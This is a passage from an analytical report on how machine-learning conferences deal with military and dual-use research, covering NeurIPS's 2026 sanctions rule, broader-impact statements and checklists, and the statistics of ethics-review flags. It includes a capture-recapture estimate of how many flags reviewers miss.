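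ICML's other legal examples are data protection law, copyright and websites' terms of use. It also asks for evidence, where appropriate, that authors followed local law, which could in principle include export controls on military technology, though few reviewers would know those controls well enough to raise them. ACL Rolling Review asks ethics reviewers to judge papers by ACL's code rather than by national or regional laws, because submissions come from many countries. This avoids the gap in the AI Act, but ACL's code has no rule on weapons.

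### The sanctions rule of March 2026

NeurIPS's strictest prohibition concerns who the authors are. On 23 March 2026 the organisers released a handbook stating that the conference's foundation, which is subject to US law, could not provide services such as peer review and publication to sanctioned organisations. Baptista reports for Reuters that earlier restrictions had applied only to the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which officials often use against militants and drug traffickers. The new handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers many more restrictions, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The Wire China reports that the tool's database included dozens of Chinese entities, such as the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

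Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and not to submit papers. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) dates the federation's statement to 25 March. Some researchers elsewhere joined in. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not referee for NeurIPS that year. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funds to attend NeurIPS and redirected the money to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights.

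NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and explained that the linked tool covered far more than the law required NeurIPS to enforce. The organisers changed the link and narrowed the text to SDNs. Under *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS now refuses submissions from any SDN and from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. The corrected page still wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

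The Wire China reported in April that, despite the apology, the association would still not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assessed scientists' work. This was a serious threat to the conference, since China had overtaken the US in papers presented there the year before. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told The Wire China his impression that many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear that a NeurIPS paper would later count against them.

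Both versions of the sanctions rule would be poor at identifying military research because they apply to papers regardless of topic. The wider version would have barred a Megvii paper on reading shop receipts but allowed a targeting paper from any contractor the US government had not sanctioned. The current version relies on a list that the government compiled for other purposes.

Still, the rule depends on information that ethics reviewers never get. Authors enter their names and affiliations when they submit, and the foundation is prepared to act on these details without revealing them to reviewers. NeurIPS could collect funders' names in the same way and let program chairs consult them when a paper's goal is in doubt.

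## What did authors disclose when they were asked about broader impact?

Conference rules leave so much to authors that disclosure depends heavily on what they write when organisers ask about consequences. The largest test came in 2020, when NeurIPS required a broader-impact statement in every paper. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in March 2018, that reviewers should make papers "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". They complained that computer scientists mostly described the benefits of their work, as if doctors wrote up a treatment and ignored its side effects.

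Hecht and colleagues would have required authors to support the impacts they described, usually with citations to research or reputable journalism. As a first rule of thumb, authors would have had to address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. After the 2018 protests at Google, anyone publishing on object detection from drones would have had to discuss Project Maven under that rule. Hecht and colleagues did not make this connection, and their opening list of harms, which includes lost jobs, faked videos and addictive apps, does not mention weapons.

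Still, the proposal suits military work well in one respect. In most cases it required authors only to list a use, and authors and reviewers often disagree about whether a use is good or bad. An author who believes in national defence could describe a targeting system's military use as a benefit, and a pacifist reviewer would have the same information. Hecht and colleagues would still have published a paper that was likely to do more harm than good, but they wanted repeatedly choosing harmful projects to count against researchers when they sought jobs and promotion.

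Besides disagreement over what counts as harm, Hecht and colleagues expected three difficulties. First, authors might object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already predict benefits with great confidence. Second, the field would need time to settle its standards, and some papers would bear an unfair share of the burden in the meantime, which the group thought was worth accepting. Third, authors might copy stock phrases from paper to paper. Hecht and colleagues disliked this, but thought that even boilerplate would improve on a literature that almost never mentioned harm.

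### The 2020 requirement

NeurIPS told authors to cover the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, both positive and negative. The official guidance was thin and unclear. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that NeurIPS said on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but said in the call for papers that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds. Although these policies were strictly compatible, an author with a sensitive use to disclose, such as a military one, had reason to wonder whether candour would be held against the paper.

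Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that they foresaw no consequences for society, and the organisers gave them a sentence to use. About 9% of submissions had no statement, although every accepted paper had to include one in its final version.

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) suggested that statements could reveal problems while researchers were still developing a technology, which would give regulators more time, and that the habit of writing them might eventually steer people towards more beneficial projects. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research unless researchers thought about consequences before they started a project. Few could have done so in 2020, because much of the work was well advanced when the requirement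 came.

Many authors seem not to have taken the exercise very seriously. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, 37 of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. Nearly 84% of the submitters wrote the statement with no help from anyone but their co-authors, and the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. More than three quarters believed that reviewers ignored the statements. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it forced them to reflect. 92% of respondents would have liked examples to work from.

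The survey is small, and people with strong feelings about the new rule were probably more likely to answer it. It also has no findings on military use. But two hours is hardly enough time for a group to find out who else might want its method, especially if none of its members know anything about defence.

### What 1,898 statements contained

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings and added the authors' affiliations and chosen subject areas. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

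To find authors who had opted out, the team assumed that any statement over 60 words was a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10%, though they had to make a judgement on 74 ambiguous statements. Subject made a much bigger difference than employer. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors and 7% for papers with only industry authors, but the industry figure is based on just eight opt-outs.

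| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

This pattern makes sense, since it is easier to say what an application is for. It also means that papers on the general methods that armed forces may adopt years later were the most likely to disclose nothing. Among applications, impact statements averaged 166 words in the 96 computer vision papers and 223 words in language processing papers, excluding GPT-3. Kalluri and colleagues found many links between computer vision and surveillance, so computer vision authors arguably had more to discuss than most. Length is a crude measure, however, since one sentence about missile guidance would tell a reader more about dual use than a page on fairness.

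Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors were willing to name harms. Words akin to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words akin to "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered synonyms of "limitation" by about two to one. The team calls this a crude proxy, because an author can imply a benefit by mentioning hospitals without using any positive word. The counts fit Nanayakkara and colleagues' close reading of statements, which found that some authors left out negative consequences and some flatly denied that there were any.

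Employers may have had some influence on what researchers disclosed. About 39% of the papers had at least one author at a company, and 13% had one at Google. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that researchers may prefer to discuss minor risks, or risks that do not threaten their organisation's interests. Researchers at a company that sells to defence ministries would have an obvious reason to avoid mentioning military use, but nobody appears to have tested this by comparing statements across employers.

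### Military use and surveillance

Neither study counts how many authors mentioned weapons or armed forces. Ashurst and colleagues published lists of the most frequent words, which include "privacy" (403 occurrences), "medical" (238) and "surveillance" (79), but no military terms. At most 79 statements, about 4%, therefore used the word "surveillance". The rarest word they list for a setting where the research might be applied is "industry", with 73 occurrences. If they would have classed "military" as such a setting, it must have appeared less often than that.

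Nanayakkara and colleagues read impact statements in random order and grouped passages into themes, stopping at 300 statements, when new ones added little. Of these, 30% discussed efficiency, 24% bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy and 10% the environment. They counted surveillance under privacy and had no separate theme for military use. The least common type of impact they counted, wider access to technology, appeared in 17 statements, so military use was probably rarer than that or else scattered among other themes.

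They quote one explicit mention of military use. A paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, first describes its benefits, then adds that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities" and concedes that its own method is no exception. This is more than most authors disclosed, but it would apply equally well to every other paper on reinforcement learning. It doesn't specify which military task the method would help with, or how much. Hecht and colleagues had asked for impacts supported by evidence, and this statement gives none.

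Some authors in the sample argued that their paper was unlikely to make misuse easier because it improved an existing capability without creating a new one. This is often true of a single paper. A drone tracker that loses its target slightly less often than the previous one will not change any army's plans. But trackers became good enough for armies through a long series of such improvements, and every author in the series could have made the same argument. Accepting it would excuse a great deal of military-relevant work.

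The 2020 statements also contained few practical suggestions. About a fifth included a way to make AI safer or more effective in use, such as having people check its output, and 24% specified who should act, sometimes policymakers or the companies deploying the system. Later researchers have studied whether authors act on the risks they name.

The number of 2020 authors who disclosed a military use therefore remains unknown, although Ashurst and colleagues released their dataset and anyone could search it for "military", "weapon" and "army" in an afternoon. Someone would have to read the matches to remove some false ones, because machine learning researchers routinely write about "attacks" and "defences" when they mean attempts to fool a model and ways to resist them. It would be more useful to also read the papers, pick out those on tasks that armed forces need, and calculate what share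 of them mentioned military use. An exact count of disclosures alone would show little about how often authors leave military use out.

### The paper checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. The 2021 program chairs concluded from a survey that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, so the chairs introduced the paper checklist, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" By 2026 the question also covered positive impacts, which makes it easier to answer "yes" with a paragraph mostly about benefits.

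The guidance under the 2026 question lists "disinformation, generating fake profiles, surveillance" as examples of malicious or unintended uses. It also mentions fairness, privacy, security, and the possibility that better image generators could help people make deepfakes. Military use is not among the examples. "Security considerations" might cover it, but a machine learning researcher could easily take the phrase to mean computer security. Under the guidance, authors should also consider harm from technology that works as intended, which would include a weapon, but they would have to think of weapons unprompted.

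Examples matter because authors copy them. Ashurst and colleagues noticed that some 2020 authors worked rigidly through the four points in the conference template. The checklist made disclosures harder to study, because authors may now spread the discussion over the whole paper, whereas in 2020 a program could extract each statement by its heading.

### Some answers from 2026

*DUST* (2026), a paper on transfer learning, the reuse of what a model has learned on one task for another, gives the emptiest kind of answer on impact: "There is no societal impact of the work performed." The sentence is copied from the checklist, where it defines "not applicable". The answer on the Code of Ethics turns the checklist question into a statement but leaves the verb unchanged, so that the research "conform, in every respect". The guidance exempts generic methods, so the authors may well have had nothing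 they were obliged to disclose. "No direct path to harm" would have been defensible, but "no societal impact" is a much bolder claim. ChatBIT's developers also adapted an existing model to a new purpose.

Papers closer to drones tend to have fuller answers, and surveillance comes up again and again:

- *FlyingDrones* (2026) presents data for estimating motion in drone footage. Its authors acknowledge a "dual-use risk", by which their checklist answer means surveillance.
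- *Dynamic Query as Budgeting for Tiny Object Detection* (2026) offers a method for finding very small objects, including in aerial images. The answer mentions misuse for surveillance or monitoring.
- *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) is about planning paths that cover an area. Its authors refer to "standard dual-use considerations for autonomous systems" and then discuss monitoring people without consent. They argue that their method works from overall densities and does not track individuals, and they hold back trained models of real places.
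- *GeoWind2Plan* (2026) predicts city winds so that drones can save energy. The answer lists noise, crowded airspace and privacy.

These are all real concerns, and a handful of papers can't show how common each kind of answer is. Still, it is striking that people who work on finding small objects from the air mentioned surveillance in their checklist answers but not artillery. This is probably partly because surveillance is one of the checklist's own examples. Authors may also feel that "dual use" already covers military uses, although a reader who doesn't know the term's history would not guess that.

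An October 2026 paper on laser fusion gives a vaguer answer about a much more sensitive subject. In inertial confinement fusion, powerful lasers compress a fuel pellet until its atoms fuse. Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, trained a model to design the laser pulse, and in simulations its new pulses raised the energy yield by 17.74% on average. They hope for clean energy but concede that people could misuse such tools to speed up work on "high-energy systems beyond the intended scientific context". Weapons scientists use experiments of this kind to study nuclear explosions without setting one off, which may be what the phrase refers to, but readers who don't know this will learn very little from it. The authors answered "not applicable" to the question on safeguards and plan to release their code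 on publication.

*RAVEN-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is specific about how it could be misused. It tests whether AI models can answer questions about video shot from an aircraft, with an ordinary camera and an infrared one recording the same events. It contains 100 pairs of videos, mostly of vehicles and ships, and 1,200 questions. An appendix lists possible misuse, including "surveillance, targeting, enforcement, border-monitoring, or military applications", and explains that someone could download the clips, label the vehicles and use the clips to train or test a tracker.

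They also say that they omitted locations, flight paths and the position of objects in the frame from the release, and that users must state their institution and purpose and wait for approval. They considered publishing only scattered still frames, which would have been less useful for tracking, but decided against it because their questions depend on how events unfold. They admit that these measures cannot prevent every misuse after download. As they describe it, the licence bans the surveillance of specific individuals and commercial use of the data but does not restrict models derived from the data. It apparently does not rule out non-commercial military research.

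This is close to what Hecht and colleagues wanted, and a reviewer could have used it to ask for tighter terms. The example may not be typical, though, because the military value of aerial infrared video is obvious, and the company that owns the footage, TerraSense Analytics, may have had its own reasons to control access. The explicit mention of military applications is also in the appendix. The main text calls the video "dual-use" without explaining the term, and a reviewer who read only that far could easily have thought only of privacy.

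### A language model to check the checklist

In 2024, NeurIPS also tried to improve checklist answers by offering authors an assistant, based on a language model, that compared their answers with their paper before they submitted it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) describes the trial, for which authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey afterwards, more than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and 70% intended to revise their paper or their answers. Among 52 responses about problems, the most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate (20) or too strict (14).

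The volunteers were probably more motivated than the average author, and intending to revise is easier than revising, though the researchers found substantive changes in some papers that authors submitted to the tool more than once. They also found that authors could get better scores by inventing justifications. With an assistant like this, *DUST* might have included a proper sentence. The assistant would do less for the drone tracker, since a paragraph on privacy adequately answers the checklist's question. The organisers would first have to add a question on military use, which a language model could then apply to more than 20,000 papers at little cost.

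### Funding statements

NeurIPS introduced a second kind of disclosure in 2020, the funding declaration in accepted papers, which researchers have given far less attention. It has a large advantage over impact statements because authors do not have to predict anything. They know whether an army funded their method, even when they cannot say whether one will want it in five years.

Readers still have to interpret the declarations. Hu and colleagues declare funding from TerraSense, the Canadian research programme Mitacs Accelerate and the US National Science Foundation. They do not say who TerraSense's customers are, and the rules do not require them to. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues declare grants from the US Department of Energy's Office of Science. The office funds civilian research, but the department is also responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, so a reader could easily read too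 much or too little into the name.

Neither of the main studies of the 2020 statements analyzed funding information. Nanayakkara and colleagues used software that copied each paper's text from the impact heading up to the acknowledgements, where authors declare their funding. Ashurst and colleagues recorded affiliations but sorted them only into academia and industry, so an army laboratory has no separate category.

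Someone could easily search the same 1,898 papers for funding from defence ministries, military research agencies and arms makers, then check whether the funded authors mentioned military use in their statements. These authors had the most reason to think of it. If most of them wrote only about privacy and efficiency, it would be hard to blame a lack of foresight, and organisers would have good grounds to ask about military use directly. Where a funding declaration includes a grant number, it might also be possible to trace the original call for proposals. Widder and colleagues found that such calls can describe battlefield uses even for basic research, so the sponsor's purpose may be on record when the paper does not mention it.

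Such a study would still miss work that armed forces adopt without funding it. Meta developed Llama with its own money, so even a complete and truthful funding statement would not have indicated that ChatBIT was possible.

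## Can reviewers find the papers that need scrutiny?

When authors leave military use out of a paper, its reviewers are the next people who could raise it. A paper usually has three to five reviewers, most of them machine learning researchers, and the ethics question is one field on a form that mainly concerns technical quality. Conference organisers have published a fair amount about how well reviewers identify papers with ethical problems in general, but nothing comparable about military research.

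### From a flag to a recommendation

At NeurIPS, one flag from a reviewer, area chair or program chair is enough to send a paper to ethics review. In 2021, the first year NeurIPS ran ethics review at full scale, reviewers had to answer yes or no to whether a paper needed it. They could then tick the kinds of expertise required from a list of seven, or "I don't know". A weapons paper would have fitted best under "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", where the form's example was human rights concerns.

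Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers in advance. An algorithm matched them to flagged papers by expertise and kept the heaviest individual load as low as possible. Each paper got two ethics reviewers, and each ethics reviewer had four or five papers. They then joined the discussion of each paper like any other reviewer. The organisers sent them every flagged paper, including those with no chance of acceptance, because they wanted all authors to learn from the feedback.

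The ethics reviewers' expertise did not match the flags very well. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 knew about discrimination and bias, for which reviewers flagged 34 papers. Only 47 had expertise in inappropriate applications, for which reviewers flagged 52. None of them were asked whether they knew about defence, weapons or the law of war, so the algorithm could not match papers on targeting with reviewers who understood it.

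An ethics reviewer's task is to "validate or disprove" the concern behind the flag, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). The guidelines mention the misuse of autonomous weapons as an example of a safety concern, a prompt that the checklist doesn't give authors. Ethics reviewers can also raise problems that nobody flagged, but only in papers that someone has flagged for another reason. If a reviewer flags the drone tracker over privacy, for example, a well-informed ethics reviewer could still ask about soldiers.

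Ethics reviewers mostly recommend adding text. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. About half (51%) asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and 27% recommended steps to reduce one. Two thirds suggested adding material, while 6% suggested removing some, such as an example attack or a questionable dataset. The reviews of 215 rejected papers were private and may well have contained harsher advice.

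NeurIPS says in its 2026 call for ethics reviewers that ethics review is not "a disciplinary or punitive process" and that rejections are rare. In past cases the program committee gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. This approach is sensible for a group with a bad consent form, but less so for one building a targeting system, because revising the paper doesn't change the project's purpose.

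Other conferences filter flags before they reach ethics reviewers. At ACL Rolling Review, reviewers and action editors (similar to area chairs) must justify each flag, and ethics chairs check it before they assign anyone. Reviewers for FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, need only decide whether a concern deserves an expert's attention, and they don't have to supply evidence. That suits military work better, because a reviewer who suspects that an army would want a method can rarely prove it.

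ICLR's program chairs did the filtering themselves in 2023. They sent papers with obvious risks to human subjects to the ethics committee, but handled papers on models with possible biases themselves if nobody had deployed the model and it posed no immediate harm. If they had applied the same test to military use, very few academic papers would have reached the committee, since armies are almost never using the work at submission. ICLR also gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Lower-scoring papers got an ethics review only if the chairs were considering them for acceptance. Because ICLR publishes rejected papers too, some could become public without an ethics review.

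The 2021 meeting of the North American chapter of the ACL (NAACL) recruited 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries and, unusually, did not let any of them review a paper from their own country. The rule was meant to reduce the chance that reviewing would have consequences for them. It would matter for defence research, because a critic of a military project could easily want that protection. But a reviewer from abroad may know less about who funds the laboratory and what the local army buys.

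### How often reviewers flag papers

Reviewers flag 3% to 8% of papers at the conferences that have published both flag and submission counts.

| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 1,797 | 143 | 8.0% |
| ICLR 2023 | not in its post | 190 | n/a |
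| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 1,100 | 5.6% |

NeurIPS (2023) called its figures for 2022 and 2023 preliminary, and they include a separate datasets track that the 2021 figure leaves out. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 500 flagged papers for 2022, not 474. The gap may come from papers flagged or unflagged late.

NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published counts of ethics flags for 2024 or 2025. The program chairs' account of the 2025 review covers reviewer fatigue, fake accounts and grossly negligent reviewers, but not ethics flags.

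Nishi and colleagues found that the number of ICLR papers flagged in public reviews rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, with 2,498 flagged over the five years. Much of the increase came from growth in the conference. If the 47,893 submissions they collected from 2021 onwards include all 19,525 for 2026, reviewers flagged at least 4.9% of papers from 2022 to 2025, not far below the 5.6% flagged in 2026.

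In the NeurIPS datasets track, reviewers flagged 25% of papers in 2022 and 11% in 2023. The ethics chairs took this drop and the lower overall rate to mean that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the rates could also have fallen because reviewers became less willing to tick the box. Deciding between these explanations requires some measure of how many papers deserved a flag.

### What became of the flagged papers

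Flags rarely decided whether a paper was accepted. In the 2020 pilot, NeurIPS sent papers to ethics advisers only if they had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, citing the program chairs, reports that the advisers received 13 papers, of which the chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed a problematic dataset.

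Ethics reviews increased enormously in 2021, but interventions did not. The program chairs accepted eight papers conditionally for ethical reasons, and all eight met the conditions. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. In total, the chairs intervened in nine of the 265 flagged papers, about 3%.

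Flagged papers did worse than submissions as a whole. NeurIPS accepted 16% of them, against 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29%, against 20% overall. The flags may not have caused the rejections, since Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. At ICLR the difference is much smaller. About 74% of the papers flagged from 2022 to 2026 were rejected or withdrawn, and about 73% of all 2026 submissions were not accepted.

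The pattern is similar elsewhere. Of ICLR's 190 flagged papers in 2023, at least 20 got a detailed review by the ethics committee and five were conditionally accepted. For 30 papers still in contention across three tracks, NAACL's ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting four on ethical grounds. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that the program chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and that six of them made it into the conference.

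These program chairs also doubted that a conference should do ethics review. They thought it came far too late and that universities' institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, were better placed to do it. They are probably right about consent forms, but relying on these boards would leave military use almost entirely unreviewed, since the boards look at harm to participants and mostly ignore what people later do with the results. A group that trains a drone tracker on existing public footage may never have to approach a board.

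The most recent detailed outcomes are from ACL's main 2024 conference. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs write that reviewers flagged 391 papers and that 75 needed a full review. The completed reviews found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24, major issues in 27 and grounds for rejection in four. The recurring subjects were data collection, attacks on language models, and the use of those models for sensitive decisions in fields such as health and law. In the published accounts from 2020 to 2024, organisers describe no conditions or rejections imposed over military use.

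### False alarms

Ethics reviewers often found nothing to worry about. In 2021, each of 202 papers had two ethics reviewers, and at least one of them saw no ethical issue in 61% of the papers. Both saw no issue in about 35%, they disagreed in about 26%, and both found an issue in the remaining 39%.

Ethics reviewers disagreed just as much about whether authors had dealt with a problem. For 82% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer thought that the authors had not acknowledged the issue. In 43% of these cases, the other reviewer thought that they had. Organisers have given little guidance on how much discussion of an issue is enough, and none for military use.

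Many false alarms had ordinary causes. The 2021 form wrongly listed plagiarism as an ethical issue, so reviewers sent plagiarism cases to people who were not supposed to handle them. In 2022 reviewers could still tick the box without choosing an area, and they did so for 115 of 419 main-track papers. The ethics chairs had to read all 115 and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Alikhani and Prabhakaran describe the same problem at ACL Rolling Review, where a large majority of flags had no justification or only the word "None".

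They also tell reviewers not to flag a paper just because it has no ethics section. The action editor handles that omission, much as the area chair handles a missing dual-use discussion at NeurIPS.

### One set of papers, two committees

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because nobody keeps a list of the papers that everyone overlooked. The best evidence comes from an experiment on a different question, how much acceptance at NeurIPS depended on luck. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which its four authors ran as program chairs in 2021. They copied a random 10% of submissions and gave each original and its copy to separate committees, with different reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. The committees did not know about the experiment, and the submitting authors learned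 of it only just before the first reviews came out.

The two committees disagreed about acceptance for 23% of the 882 duplicated papers still under review by then, and each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Ethics flags were much less consistent. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers.

If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap between the two committees would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 of a paper. The actual overlap was three papers, about five times as many, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But about 87% of the papers that one committee flagged were not flagged by the other.

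These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many papers deserved a flag, by a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. If few fish in the second net have marks, the lake must hold many more than the first net caught. Here, one committee flagged 23 papers, which correspond to the marked fish. The other committee flagged 22 papers, including 3 of those 23, which suggests that the first committee had found about 3 in 22 of all the papers worth flagging. The total would be 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169 papers, and each committee would have caught roughly one in seven.

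That would be 19% of the 882 papers. At the same rate, about 1,750 of the 9,122 submissions to NeurIPS 2021 would have deserved a flag, and reviewers flagged 265.

The estimate is fragile, partly because it rests on three papers. With an overlap of four it would fall to 127, and with two it would rise to 253. A standard correction for small samples gives 137. It also depends on three assumptions:

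- the two committees worked independently
- every flag was correct
- every paper that deserved a flag was equally easy to spot

The experiment took good care of independence, but the other two assumptions are false.

False alarms push the estimate up. A reviewer who flags a paper out of irritation adds to one committee's count of 23 or 22, but the other committee is unlikely to flag the same paper, so the overlap hardly grows. The ethics reviewers' verdicts can be used to estimate the error roughly. Suppose that the 35% of flags that both ethics reviewers dismissed were false alarms, and that the three shared papers had real problems. Then one committee made about 15 correct flags and the other 14, which gives 70 papers and a catch rate of about one in five. If one dismissal is enough to count a flag as a false alarm, each committee made about nine correct flags. The total then falls to 27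 papers and the catch rate rises to one in three, so each committee still missed most of the papers.

The estimate is too low when some problems are easier to spot than others. Suppose the 882 papers included ten with an obvious problem, which a committee would flag half the time, and 200 with a subtle problem, which it would flag 5% of the time. Each committee would flag 15 papers on average, five obvious and ten subtle, and three papers would be flagged by both. The formula would then give 15 × 15 / 3, or 75 papers, instead of the true 210. Most of the shared papers would have obvious problems, so the apparent catch rate of one in five would be four times the true rate for subtle ones.

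These errors work in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether 169 is too high or too low. For military work, the bigger worry is whether committees can recognize it. A committee might catch a targeting paper well over a third of the time, but the drone tracker is harder to spot, and for a more efficient way to adapt language models the chance is probably close to zero. The experiment couldn't reveal this, because neither committee would have flagged the paper.

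The overlap between reviewers' flags gives a partial check. In 2021, more than one reviewer flagged the same paper in only eight of 9,122 submissions, about 3% of the flagged papers. With three reviewers working separately on each paper, we would expect about this much overlap if each reviewer caught 3% of the papers worth flagging. A committee would then catch about 9%. This is a little lower than one in seven, perhaps because a reviewer who could see a colleague's flag had no reason to add another. False alarms distort both estimates in the same way.

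Nishi and colleagues saw the same pattern at ICLR. In most of the 25 review histories they read, one reviewer raised the ethical concern and the others kept to technical matters. A committee may therefore miss a military application if none of its members happens to read defence news.

### Where a military paper would show up

NeurIPS has never counted flags for military use. The nearest category in its statistics is inappropriate potential applications and impact.

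| Year | Papers flagged for inappropriate applications | All flagged main-track papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 52 | 265 | 19.6% |
| 2022 | 47 | 362 | 13.0% |
| 2023 | 76 | 395 | 19.2% |

The share for 2023 differs from the 21.0% that the organisers published because they divided that year's counts by 362, the number of flagged papers in 2022. All their percentages for 2023 are therefore slightly too high. In their headline comparison, they reported that reviewers flagged discrimination and bias at nearly triple the previous year's rate, but with the right total the share rose from 13.0% to 30.9%, a 2.4-fold increase.

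The dip in 2022 probably came more from the form than from the research. That year reviewers chose no area for 80 of the flagged papers and "I don't know" for another 38. From 2023 they had to choose at least one area, and most categories grew.

Even the 76 papers flagged in 2023 are a very rough guide to the number of military papers. The category covers fake news and police profiling, among other things, so military papers may have been a small part of it. But a reviewer worried about a drone tracker could have flagged it under privacy, which had 91 flags, or under failure to comply with the Code of Ethics, which was new in 2023 and had 53. If all 76 had been military papers, they would have made up only 0.6% of the main track's 12,345 submissions. By 2024 NeurIPS had replaced the list with one that has no category for applications, so the series can't be continued.

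The public ethics reviews from 2021 are more informative than the counts. Liu and colleagues list the themes that reviewers raised, which include bias, dubious datasets, privacy, surveillance and the environment, but not military use. Some ethics reviewers did think carefully about who might want a general method. One paper offered a way to identify individuals from a few of their decisions, and its ethics reviewer pointed out that marketers and law enforcement would probably be interested. Another reviewer said that a paper on a very "upstream" method, far from any application, should still discuss what people could use it for.

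In about 15% of the reviews, the ethics reviewer treated the problem as common to a whole subfield. Some excused general methods for this reason. One accepted that people could misuse a technique for generating images but did not think this should stop publication, because the concern was not "particularly unique" to that technique. Some authors had defended their own papers in much the same way in their 2020 impact statements. Liu and colleagues found that other reviewers instead asked authors to explain how a known problem in their field applied to their own work.

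Liu and colleagues also found that ethics reviewers addressed the concern that had led to the flag in about 90% of reviews. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers counted a review as consistent if the original reviewer gave no reason for the flag, or if the ethics reviewer addressed only one of several concerns. For example, if a reviewer flagged a paper for both privacy and human rights because of possible army use, an ethics review that addressed only privacy would have counted as consistent.

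Nobody seems to have counted military flags directly at ICLR, although the flagged reviews are public. Someone could search the reviews of the 2,498 flagged papers for mentions of weapons or armed forces, read the matches, and see how many led to a reply from a specialist.

### Late keyword searches

Late in the 2021 review, the NeurIPS program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers with ethical problems that no reviewer had flagged. Some used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Others generated biometric data, such as faces or voices, or were about surveillance. The organisers did not publish the number of papers found, which would have given a second way to estimate how many such papers reviewers miss.

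In 2022 the ethics chairs repeated the search with words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", chosen because these topics had caused difficulty before. Neither account mentions a search for military terms. Bengio and colleagues recommended that later organisers run keyword searches early and systematically.

The timing was a serious weakness. In 2021, ethics reviewers received their papers only after the first reviews were in, while authors were already writing their responses. Ethics reviewers had even less time with papers identified later. They had found that they had to read the whole paper to judge whether authors had thought about a problem, because the authors' pointers in the checklist were not enough.

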